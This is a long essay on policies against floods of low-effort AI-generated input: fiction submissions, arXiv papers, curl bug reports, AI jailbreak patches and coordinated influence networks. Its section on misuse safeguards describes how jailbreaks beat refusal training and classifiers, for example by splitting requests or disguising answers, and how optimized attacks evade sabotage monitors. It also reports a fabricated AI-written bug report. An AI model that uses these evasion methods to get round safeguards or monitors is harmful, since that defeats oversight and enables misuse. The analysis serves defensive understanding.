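In early 2023 the American science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* paid 12 cents a word, or $600 for a 5,000-word story, and usually received about 1,100 submissions a month. Its editor, Neil Clarke, already had to deal with people who wanted to be published without doing the work. Geek News Central's *Clarkesworld Is Being Flooded With AI-Generated Submissions* (2023) reports that nearly all of them were plagiarists, who put their own names on other people's stories or reworded them with software, often clumsily. Before October 2022 Clarke banned fewer than 25 people a month. Fast Company Middle East reports that the number rose to 50 in December, just after ChatGPT came out, and to almost 120 in January.

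According to a news report reposted on RallyPoint, Clarke had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones in February by about noon on the 20th, and he expected the month's total to be twice the usual. He closed submissions, telling Kotaku that the alternative was to "play whack-a-mole all day".

Clarke said he recognized machine-written stories by traits in the documents, the prose and the way people submitted them, but he declined to give details. He thought no detection software was reliable enough. *Problems at Clarkesworld* (Adelaide Fan Review, 2023) quotes him as having "no doubt" that he had mistaken some machine-written stories for ordinary bad fiction and rejected them, so the count of 500 is probably too low. After comparing notes with other editors, he concluded that well-paid magazines that were always open to submissions were affected most, because websites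 promoting ways to "write for money" sent people to them.

The magazine reopened the next month. It still pays authors and takes open submissions, but it now relies partly on what it knows about each author. If Clarke is sure that a story is machine-written, he bans the sender. If he only suspects it, he rejects the story and flags the author for closer scrutiny next time. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) counts 14,805 submissions in 2025, excluding those that led to bans. That was about 130 more a month than the year before, and the number of suspicious stories rose by about the same amount. The number of apparently genuine stories therefore hardly changed, which suggests that the flood has not driven many writers away.

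Some honest writers are probably harmed. Clarke thinks a model may have translated some of the suspicious stories, so an author who writes in another language and uses software to translate the story into English can be rejected and flagged. But the magazine has done well. *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades* (Liptak, 2026) reports that it reached its twentieth anniversary and issue 241 in October 2026, and The Grinder, a directory of fiction markets, lists its current rate as 14 cents a word.

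Other publications also became harder to get into. Wildhouse Publishing (2026), a small press, recalls that *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* temporarily closed online submissions a few months after *Clarkesworld*. Others then closed with no reopening date, and some editors turned to writers they already trusted. Relying on known names helps keep out generated text, but it also keeps out writers who have never published anything.

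### Volume caps and prior review

A cap on submissions doesn't require the platform to decide who or what wrote them. In September 2023 Amazon limited accounts on Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, to three new titles a day. It said that it had not seen a spike in publishing, that the change would affect very few publishers, and that those affected could ask for an exception.

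A limit of three titles a day allows 1,095 a year, so it doesn't restrict an ordinary novelist. It barely restricts a patient spammer either, since somebody with ten accounts can publish almost 11,000 books a year. Spammers are now limited by the number of accounts they can open, so the cap is only as strong as Amazon's ability to stop one person from opening several. The cap also gives Amazon more time to notice a bad account before it has published thousands of books. As in the earlier cost example, closing an account hurts a spammer more when it happens early.

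The magazine *Strange Horizons* announced that it would accept 1,000 stories in its April 2025 general submissions and then close its portal. This cap limits the editors' workload whether people or machines write the stories, but it gives places to whoever submits first, so a writer who has to wait until after work to submit might find the portal closed. If machine-written stories made up the same share as at *Clarkesworld* in February 2023, they would take about 420 of the 1,000 places.

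arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, chose to borrow other people's judgement. On 31 October 2025 it announced that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. A review article summarizes existing research and a position paper argues for a view, so a language model can produce a passable one without running an experiment. arXiv said that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and that most were little more than annotated bibliographies. Its rules had never guaranteed either type a place, but moderators had accepted good ones at their discretion.

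The scarce resource is now a favourable decision from reviewers, which takes months and which authors can't generate themselves. Honest authors have to wait, which can matter a great deal for a position paper about a current dispute. The rule also shifts screening to volunteer reviewers at journals and conferences, who face their own flood of submissions. And it covers only two types of paper, so an author could add a small experiment to a literature review and submit it as research. To judge the rule, arXiv would have to check whether thin research papers became more common as literature reviews declined, and how many good literature reviews never appeared.

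### Paying for reports of security flaws

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and phones, cars, televisions and servers all use it. Anyone can report a security flaw in it. From April 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer.

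*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports Stenberg's account of the friction that security reporting used to involve. Reporters put a lot of time into finding a problem, and maintainers then put time into checking it. With a language model, reporters could skip the work of finding one. One report from May 2025 included a demonstration and debugger output, but the function it described did not exist in curl and the debugging session was fake.

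About 5% of the reports curl's security team received in the first half of 2025 were genuine vulnerabilities, compared with roughly one in six in the past. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. The team therefore spent 9 to 72 hours per confirmed flaw when one report in six was genuine, and 30 to 240 hours when one in 20 was. Some of the team's seven members had only about three hours a week for curl.

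Stenberg first tried smaller fixes. He added a question asking whether the reporter had used AI, but people answered it honestly for only three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Publishing the worst reports to shame their senders helped a little. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that a bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems.

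On 4 February Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty might not make much difference. Three weeks later, *curl security moves again* (2026) reported that the flood had "dried out substantially", though Stenberg wondered whether this was because the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a bounty platform, to GitHub. The project returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. Reports then came in faster than ever, reaching more than one a day by late May, four to five times the 2024 rate (*curl up 2026 summary* (2026)). For several days in October the project received about ten a day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026.

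Removing the reward therefore did not keep the queue short. In February, a member of Stenberg's audience said that reports had risen by 600% at a project that had never offered a bounty. Platforms that stop paying for slop videos remove most of the reason to make them, but somebody who reports a flaw may want credit, or may sincerely believe that a chatbot has found something terrible.

### Does "machine-written" still mean "worthless"?

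*High-Quality Chaos*, which Stenberg published in April 2026, says that slop had stopped being a problem and that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to its level before the flood, although almost every report now involved AI.

| Reports to curl | Use of AI | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | Little or none | About 1 in 6 |
| First half of 2025 | About 20% obvious slop | About 5% |
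| Spring 2026 | Nearly all | 15–16% |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | All | 11%, by a stricter standard |

Stenberg once said, as quoted by the technology site Manual do Usuário, that curl had yet to receive a single valid report made with AI's help. By the time the bounty ended, he knew of more than a hundred good ones (*curl Removes Bug Bounties*). In October 2026, he wrote in *ignore the slop* that curl had received hundreds of reports in the past few months and "every single one had AI involved to some extent". He can still usually tell from the length and wording that AI was involved, but this no longer helps him sort the reports, because it is true of both good and bad ones.

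The bounty's end cannot explain the improvement. Stenberg said in etn.se's *New problem* that the main reason was better tools, and that many other projects had seen the same change. People from more than 20 projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, agreed in his informal poll. Those who answered were probably the ones getting a flood of reports, but their projects had not all changed their rules in the same month.

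The most detailed count covers findings from OSS-Scanner, a service the AI company Anthropic uses to look for flaws in important free software. In November it sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs at all. The last one had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 findings identified something worth fixing, though most were less serious than reported. Of the other reports curl received in 2026, about 43% described ordinary bugs. If another 15% were vulnerabilities, as in the spring, roughly 40% described no real problem, compared with about 9% of the scanner's findings.

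This is one project's experience with one scanner it had invited, and the maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability. But a rule against machine-written reports would have done harm here. In October curl released an early update to fix a high-severity flaw, only its third since 2021. Anthropic had found the flaw, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 14 November 2026.

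AI authorship was only a surface feature. It predicted worthless reports in 2025 because the people using AI mostly didn't check its output and the tools were poor. Within about a year, the tools had improved and it no longer did. A better test is whether the maintainers can reproduce the problem on their own computers, and Stenberg says that AI-assisted reports now often include a good way to do so. That test would have exposed the fake debugging session, but it doesn't show whether a strange result endangers anyone. Many of the new reports involve combinations of settings that no real user is likely to choose.

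Curl's latest measures are meant to protect maintainers' time, which is now the scarce resource. Since 26 October, the project has handled reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026) admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws. The project also limits each contributor to two open code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI, and asks people in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* to explain problems briefly in their own words.

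None of this has cleared the backlog. On 5 December, Stenberg wrote in his weekly email that Anthropic had sent another 25 findings and that the team would leave them until after its next release. He also reported that curl had more first-time code authors in 2026 than in any other year, and that many were using AI for "help and confidence", so a ban on AI would have excluded some of them too.

### Charging to submit

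A fee directly replaces the effort that sending a submission used to take. If sending a report costs $10, nobody can send a thousand on a whim. A deposit that is refunded for good submissions seems fairer, because only people who waste the reader's time lose money. It also targets careless senders much better than ending rewards for submissions does.

Suppose a careful researcher is right in half of her reports and a careless one in 1% of his. The bounty is $500, and the alternative is to keep offering it but ask for a $10 deposit.

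| Expected effect per report | Right half the time | Right 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from ending the $500 reward | $250 | $5 |
| Loss from adding a $10 deposit | $5 | $9.90 |
| Result with both reward and deposit | $245 gain | $4.90 loss |

When a project ends its rewards, the people who submit the most valuable reports lose the most money. Stenberg expected some skilled professionals to leave and thought the project might have to accept it. The confirmed rate later rose, so others seem to have made up for any who left. The deposit would deter careless reporters who knew how poor their chances were. But a reporter who believed the chatbot and expected a $10,000 reward would think it worth risking $10, at least until he had lost it several times.

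The effect of a submission fee also depends on what counts as a good report. One reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 and paying back $20 for each report the project accepted as real. Reporters would break even if they were right half the time. The average sender to curl in spring 2026 would have lost about $7 a report if only vulnerabilities counted, but would have come out slightly ahead if ordinary bugs counted too.

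In 2025 Stenberg considered charging a refundable fee to submit a report, and thought it would probably reduce the number of reports significantly. But he called it "rather hostile" for a project that wants to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money. A fee could also deter someone who finds a serious flaw from reporting it, leaving it unfixed in phones that use curl.

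Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* quotes Clarke rejecting submission fees for *Clarkesworld* because they would sacrifice too many legitimate authors. A few dollars matters much more to a student in a poor country than to an established American writer. A deposit would not solve this. A magazine rejects nearly all the honest stories it receives, so if it refunded only the authors whose stories it bought, almost everyone would be paying a fee. To refund every honest author, it would first have to identify the machine-written stories, which Clarke already finds difficult.

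The organizers of IJCAI-ECAI 2026, an academic conference on AI, tried to spare newcomers by charging according to volume. They charged $100 per paper but waived the fee for any paper whose authors appeared on no other submission. Somebody could avoid the fee by listing a different invented author on every paper, so the policy works only if the organizers can tell who the authors are.

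## Patches against misuse of AI models

Developers of public chatbots want them to answer nearly all requests, but train their models to refuse help with such things as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Many also add *safeguard classifiers*, separate models that screen inputs and outputs. An input that gets the forbidden help anyway is a *jailbreak*. A developer who learns of one can patch the safeguards, but as with a spam filter, the question is whether the patch works on attacks it was not trained on.

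A patch that blocks a known attack may not make other attacks harder or prevent harm, so its success is easy to overstate. A developer can test whether a known attack still works in an afternoon. Measuring how much harder attacks have become takes skilled people and a lot of time, and hardly anyone has measured how much harm patches prevent.

### Refusal training

A language model that has only learned to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse requests. In refusal training, people or another model compare possible answers to a request, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred answers more likely. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is a refusal. The model has to generalize from these examples rather than follow a list of forbidden words.

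*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave two reasons why safety training fails. One is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and they penalize it for refusing harmless ones. An attacker can add harmless-looking instructions that make an answer more likely than a refusal. The other is *mismatched generalization*. A model learns language from a wide range of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it can understand requests phrased in ways that its refusal training never covered.

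By the scarce-resource test, refusal training was weak from the start because it relied on unfamiliar phrasings being hard to produce. In an early evaluation, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, tried basic jailbreaks on four of them. The models gave harmful answers in 90–100% of cases when the testers repeated the same attack five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

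Leading developers have since stopped relying on refusals alone, and the refusals themselves have improved. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says that Astra is better at avoiding unnecessary refusals, so the gain does not come just from refusing more requests overall. But mismatched generalization persists. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks a model resists individually can still succeed in combination.

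### Patching after one example

By 2024, attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore asked in *Rapid Response* how much a developer could achieve by patching quickly instead of trying to build a perfect defence.

They took six known attack strategies and three language models, each protected by a filter on incoming requests. They gave the defence as few as one successful example of each strategy. Another language model then tried to write 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests, and the defence learned from these together with harmless conversations. They then tested it on new harmful requests that used the same strategies, and on unseen variants of those strategies.

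The best defence retrained the filter on the imitations. It cut the success rate of familiar strategies by a factor of more than 240 and that of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15, while hardly increasing refusals of harmless requests. The patch generalized well, but an attacker who altered the strategy was still roughly 16 times as likely to get past it as one who repeated it.

The gap probably arises because all the imitations are based on one example. They share its accidental features as well as its essential ones, and a filter can learn either. This explanation is supported by another defence in the study, in which a language model wrote text patterns to match the attacks, a modern version of the handwritten rules Graham abandoned in 2002. After one example, the patterns cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants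 than the retrained filter did. The retrained filter also improved with more imitations. Averaged over familiar attacks and variants, 12% of attacks got past it when it was trained on no imitations, and about 1.3% when it was trained on the most.

The variants closely resembled attacks the defence had already seen, so the 15-fold figure does not measure how well a patch would work against an entirely new kind of attack. The simulated attackers also did not study the patch and adapt to it, though Peng and colleagues warn that real attackers might. And no one can patch a jailbreak until someone notices it. That is tolerable if each failure does little damage, but not if a single answer could cause a disaster.

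A real patch from June 2026 shows what developers usually report. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers then found a way to get it to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. (A blocked request goes to an older model, so a false positive costs the user less than a flat refusal would.)

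The 99% figure is comparable to the 240-fold reduction in *Rapid Response* because both apply to repeats of a known attack. Anthropic published no figure for variants of the technique, which a determined attacker would try next, and did not say how many more harmless requests the classifier flags.

### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that starts from a subject, such as chemical weapons, whereas a patch starts from a known attack. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. The list for chemical weapons allows the model to explain high-school chemistry but not to help anyone acquire restricted chemicals.

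A language model without refusal training then writes many requests and answers for every category. Software translates and rewords them or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another program generates new attacks. Two classifiers are trained on all of this, along with harmless text supplied by contractors. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it. The permitted categories matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry may treat all chemistry as forbidden.

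An attacker can reword a request endlessly but cannot change its subject without giving up the information they want. Graham had the same idea about spammers, who could disguise a sales pitch but still had to make it. The classifier must still recognize the subject when it is disguised, and Anthropic has tested how well several versions of the classifier do this.

| | 2025 prototype | Improved 2025 version | 2026 successor |
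|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | Automated attacks | Human attackers, about 1,736 hours |
| Outcome | No universal jailbreak | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% | One serious weakness, no universal jailbreak |
| Refusals | About 44% of all traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of traffic |
| Added computing cost | High | 23.7% | About 1% |

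A *universal jailbreak* is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions on a subject. In the prototype's test, participants could earn up to $15,000 for a strategy that got the model to answer ten questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model would, but nobody found one. However, the prototype refused 44% of its traffic, too much for any company to sell it as a chatbot, so the 3,000 hours of testing provide little direct evidence about the version that people could use.

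The improved version faced automated attacks, including 5,681 that used techniques left out of its training data. It blocked over 95% of these, which is good evidence that it generalized. However, the same research team assembled both the attacks and the defence, and the attacks did not change when they failed. The 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals amounts to 19 of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would probably be wrongly refused more often than the average user.

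### Five days without a winner

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get a model guarded by these classifiers to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's account of the challenge, reports 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of attempts. For the first five days nobody got answers to all eight questions. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

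The rules made the attackers' task easier in two ways. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also did not patch the classifiers during the week, although it could do so in ordinary use. But the attackers had only seven days, and a well-funded group could keep trying for longer.

Further testing found two broad weaknesses, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the way the classifiers divided the work. Attackers could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces for the model to put together, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the question. The successor system reads each answer together with its question. To save money, it screens every conversation with a check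 on the model's internal calculations, which takes very little computation, and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier.

Disguising a request also made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. An attacker who evades the safeguards may therefore receive bad advice, and a novice would have trouble noticing. But the large difference between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

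The new design is probably harder to break than the older one, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the totals. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 attempts on the new one. If the two designs were equally easy to break, testers would have found about 3.7 weaknesses in the new one on average, and they would have found one or none about one time in nine by chance.

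How much the refusal rate improved depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but in Cunningham and colleagues' side-by-side figures the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The reduction in added computation, from nearly a quarter to about 1%, is much clearer. It makes screening every conversation practical, whereas running a large language model over every incoming email looked impractical.

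### When the attacker can respond

Passing a test is weaker evidence if the attacker has had little chance to adapt. No one in the paid testing programme found a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the 2026 system. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

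The same problem affects software that watches AI agents for sabotage. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a monitor that missed at most 0.5% of harmful actions in standard tests, but up to 23% after researchers optimized the attacks. The plain spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues tested in 2004 failed in much the same way.

This matters for interpreting OpenAI's 91.5%. OpenAI says it checks Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods, which is a sensible way to confirm that earlier fixes still work. It also ran new rounds of automated attacks. A high score on a fixed set of jailbreaks shows that the model resists that set, and the set becomes easier to pass each time the developer trains the model against similar jailbreaks.

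### How long an expert needs

A more useful measure is how much work a skilled attacker has to do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and over seven hours in the later one.

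That is an increase of about 40 times, but the expert broke the earlier system with a jailbreak that was already public and had to invent a new one for the later system. Blocking known attacks therefore helps, because an attacker can no longer just look one up. Still, two systems are too few to show a trend, and seven hours is only a day's work for an expert, though the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

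Progress has also been uneven. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems in the institute's tests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a tester said that jailbreaking the latest models from different developers might take from about 30 minutes to five hours.

The institute found almost no relationship between a model's ability and its resistance to attack, and thinks that the developer's investment in safeguards matters most. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that a weaker classifier does not, because an attacker can then hold a conversation that the classifier cannot follow. Upgrading the model without upgrading the classifier could therefore make an old safeguard obsolete even if attackers develop no new techniques.

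In the newest comparison across developers, in July 2026, FAR.AI measured the cost of jailbreaking each of four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Sol refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's cyber tests. The two sets of attacks were different, but the contrast suggests that OpenAI's classifiers, and not just the model's own refusals, accounted for much of Sol's resistance.

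The result also makes it likely that misuse will shift to less-defended models. Someone who can jailbreak one model for $300 has little reason to spend weeks jailbreaking another, unless only the better-defended model can do what they need.

For models released after that, the available figures come mostly from the developers. The institute does not appear to have published expert hours for any model from late 2026. Its access to models may also become a problem. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models.

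These safeguards rely on expert time being scarce, and automated attack tools could make it cheaper. The cost of each use also depends on how often an attacker can reuse a jailbreak, which is expensive to find but costs almost nothing to copy. Suppose a jailbreak costs $1,000 to find. If it works 10,000 times before the developer patches it, each use costs 10 cents. If it works only 20 times, each use costs $50. A patch that blocks only the exact attack can therefore still raise the cost of misuse, if new jailbreaks remain expensive to find and the developer patches them quickly.

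### Does blocking the answer prevent the harm?

Just after Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers on sensitive topics, including explosives, and said that he had jailbroken the model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that he had not jailbroken its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to provide meaningful help with a high-risk activity such as developing biological weapons. The company benefits from a strict definition, but its argument has merit, because an answer can sound alarming and still contain only information found in library books.

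The flaws described in Amazon's report are a clearer example. Anthropic investigated and found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. By this account, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, so the patch that blocked it in over 99% of cases can't have prevented much harm.

In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that takes this into account. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the other three factors don't count. One example is a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This jailbreak would have been serious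 in December 2021, before any other tool could have found the flaw, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Biological weapons are different because a beginner might gain a lot from a model's help. In one of the UK institute's studies, non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a difficult virus experiment, compared with those who had only the internet. This suggests that such help is worth withholding, although making a weapon takes much more than writing a plan.

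A project with many steps also gives a safeguard many chances to interfere. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If partial information were never enough, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker cannot retry. With a universal jailbreak the steps are no longer independent, because whatever gets him past one will probably get him past the rest, so developers worry much more about universal jailbreaks than about isolated bad answers.

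None of this measures harm that a safeguard has prevented. The UK institute makes the more modest argument that strong safeguards on the leading models give governments and companies more time to prepare before equally capable models without good protection become available. It expects that to happen eventually, because building a model with any given ability gets cheaper every year.

### Why biology is easier to guard than hacking

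The institute found that safeguards were strongest against biological misuse and that jailbreaks for other harmful requests were often much easier to find. Developers have put more effort into biology. Some of their classifiers cover only one subject, and one trained on biological weapons doesn't block other kinds of misuse. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for the most dangerous biological details, so developers can refuse these requests without annoying many customers.

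Computer security has no such boundary, because a programmer who wants to fix a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it both need to find it first. A classifier that blocked every search for flaws would also block the kind of work that led to curl's early update in October.

Anthropic therefore sorts cyber requests into four groups for Fable 5.

| Type of request | Example | What the classifiers should do |
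|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, or installing security updates | Allow |

The low-risk row shows the drawback of being careful. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a disguised dangerous one has to look very safe to get through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A smaller margin would reduce pointless refusals for programmers but leave more gaps for attackers.

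Fraud is even harder to detect. Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover scams that involve no malware or other hacking, though the company has separate classifiers for some of the subjects they leave out. A supplier and a fraudster could both ask for a polite email telling an accounts department about new bank details, and better training cannot help a classifier tell them apart if their requests are identical.

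The same is true of breaking into a company's network as a test. According to Anthropic, the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who does the work and under what authorization. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block such work for everyone until Anthropic has better ways to give access only to people it knows to be legitimate. OpenAI has trained Astra to be more cautious with people flagged as potentially high risk, so its refusals depend partly on the user.

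## Account bans, identity checks and downloadable models

A classifier can't distinguish a supplier from a fraudster who types the same request, but the account may reveal the fraudster. It might share a computer with 50 other accounts, or be used to request the same letter in the names of 50 companies. Social networks already relied on this kind of evidence before generative AI, because they had the same difficulty with political propaganda.

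### Facebook's rule against coordinated deception

In 2018 Facebook began announcing removals for *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*. Gleicher and Rodriguez (2018), in *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook*, defined this as groups of accounts or pages working together to deceive people about their identity and purpose. They announced the removal of 559 pages and 251 accounts. Many had used fake accounts to send readers to websites that made money from advertising. Such networks increasingly used sensational political stories to attract readers.

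Posts in manipulation campaigns often looked like ordinary political argument. Gleicher (2019), in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, explained that most are not provably false and would be acceptable if honest people shared them. Facebook therefore made the rule apply regardless of content. For example, a hundred residents who oppose a dam may agree to post about it on the same evening, but a contractor may not invent a hundred residents to post about it, even if everything they write about the dam is true.

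Outsiders know less about how Facebook decides that accounts belong together. *Hoodwinked* (2020), by ISD, a group that researches disinformation, called the policy "somewhat cloaked in mystery". Case descriptions in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) give some idea. One network renamed several dormant pages at the same moment, just before a campaign, and another posted identical text from different accounts in quick succession.

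Large networks are easier to find because every pair of accounts is another chance for a mistake that links them, such as sharing a device. Ten accounts make 45 pairs, and 1,000 accounts make 499,500. If one pair in 10,000 left a visible link, an investigator would probably find no links among the ten accounts but about 50 among the thousand. Using a language model to write better posts for all 1,000 accounts would not remove those links.

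Accounts were never scarce. Sandberg (2018), then Facebook's chief operating officer, told the US Senate that the company had disabled 1.27 billion fake accounts in six months and that its systems prioritized signals that are "more difficult for bad actors to disguise". By the scarce-resource test, the rule relied on how hard it was to use many accounts together while making them look independent.

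### Generated faces, comments and people

Meta was calm about generative AI in its early assessments. In May 2024 its threat disruption director, David Agranovich, said that existing defences "already apply and appear to be effective" (Dawn). That August, Meta said the technology gave operators only incremental gains, although it could produce unique images that evade automatic detection (ANSA, 2024).

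Two years later, Meta found generative AI in every influence network it described. A Russian operation invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, and used AI to generate portraits of its fictitious analysts and matching videos of them speaking to the camera. An operation based in Israel used AI to write relevant comments, which clusters of fake accounts posted to make its main accounts look popular. Meta removed 1,044 Instagram and 215 Facebook accounts in that case.

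Meta says it identified all these networks through behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts. This evidence is limited because Meta can describe only the networks it found. The rule also requires evidence of deception, so nearly every removal will involve behavioural evidence.

The Burke Institute also came to Meta's attention partly because its operators used ChatGPT to write a few posts promoting it. OpenAI noticed Russian-speaking users generating the posts and shared what it knew with Meta. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a check of 36 articles on the institute's website, of which 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

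Outsiders can look for coordination too. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, published in March 2026 by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics laboratory, DFRLab, describes 26 channels in English and Russian. They mixed real news with invented events, such as a Russian attack that destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. Near-identical videos appeared on different channels, sometimes with another channel's branding still on them. Several channels switched from covering Armenia and Azerbaijan to covering Ukraine at around the same time. Eight paused together and later resumed together.

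Similar topics and thumbnails are weak evidence of a common operator, because news channels all cover the same events and unrelated producers copy successful videos. It is much harder to explain without a common operator why eight channels paused and restarted together. DFRLab also found leftover chatbot phrases and garbled lettering, which a more careful producer would remove.

The channels had more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, over a billion of them on one channel. Some channels were years old, and DFRLab suspects they were repurposed in 2025, so part of the total may predate the AI videos. When DFRLab published its findings, 23 of the 26 channels were still active. Their survival doesn't show that they had hidden their connections from YouTube, which can see logins and payment details that DFRLab can't. YouTube may not have looked, or may have decided that the channels broke no rule.

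Generating posts is easier than finding an audience for them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian-linked user who generated seven posts from one prompt, six of which appeared on different X accounts. The most successful, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, drew over 150,000 views, while the least successful, posted by an account with 827 followers, drew 57. Six posts are a small sample, but the gap is very large for texts generated from the same prompt.

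| What investigators can check | Can an operator fake it cheaply? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Profile photo, or one face across several videos | Yes | The Burke Institute's imaginary analysts |
| Fluent posts in the local language | Yes | AI-written comments from the Israel-based network |
| Age of the account | Yes, with planning | About 575,000 mostly dormant accounts made in Pakistan, which Meta thinks somebody was storing for later use |
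| Separate devices and locations | At a price | An Iranian network that kept different staff and devices for each of its brands |
| Independent timing | Only by coordinating less | Eight of DFRLab's channels pausing together |
| A large real audience | No | Posts from one batch that drew between 57 and 150,000 views |

Operators know what investigators look for. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese team that recommended, in its work reports, using backup accounts and separating activity so that Facebook would not detect coordination. The behavioural signals still work mainly because hiding them makes a network less useful, since accounts that avoid one another can't make one another look popular. Hiding them also takes staff and equipment.

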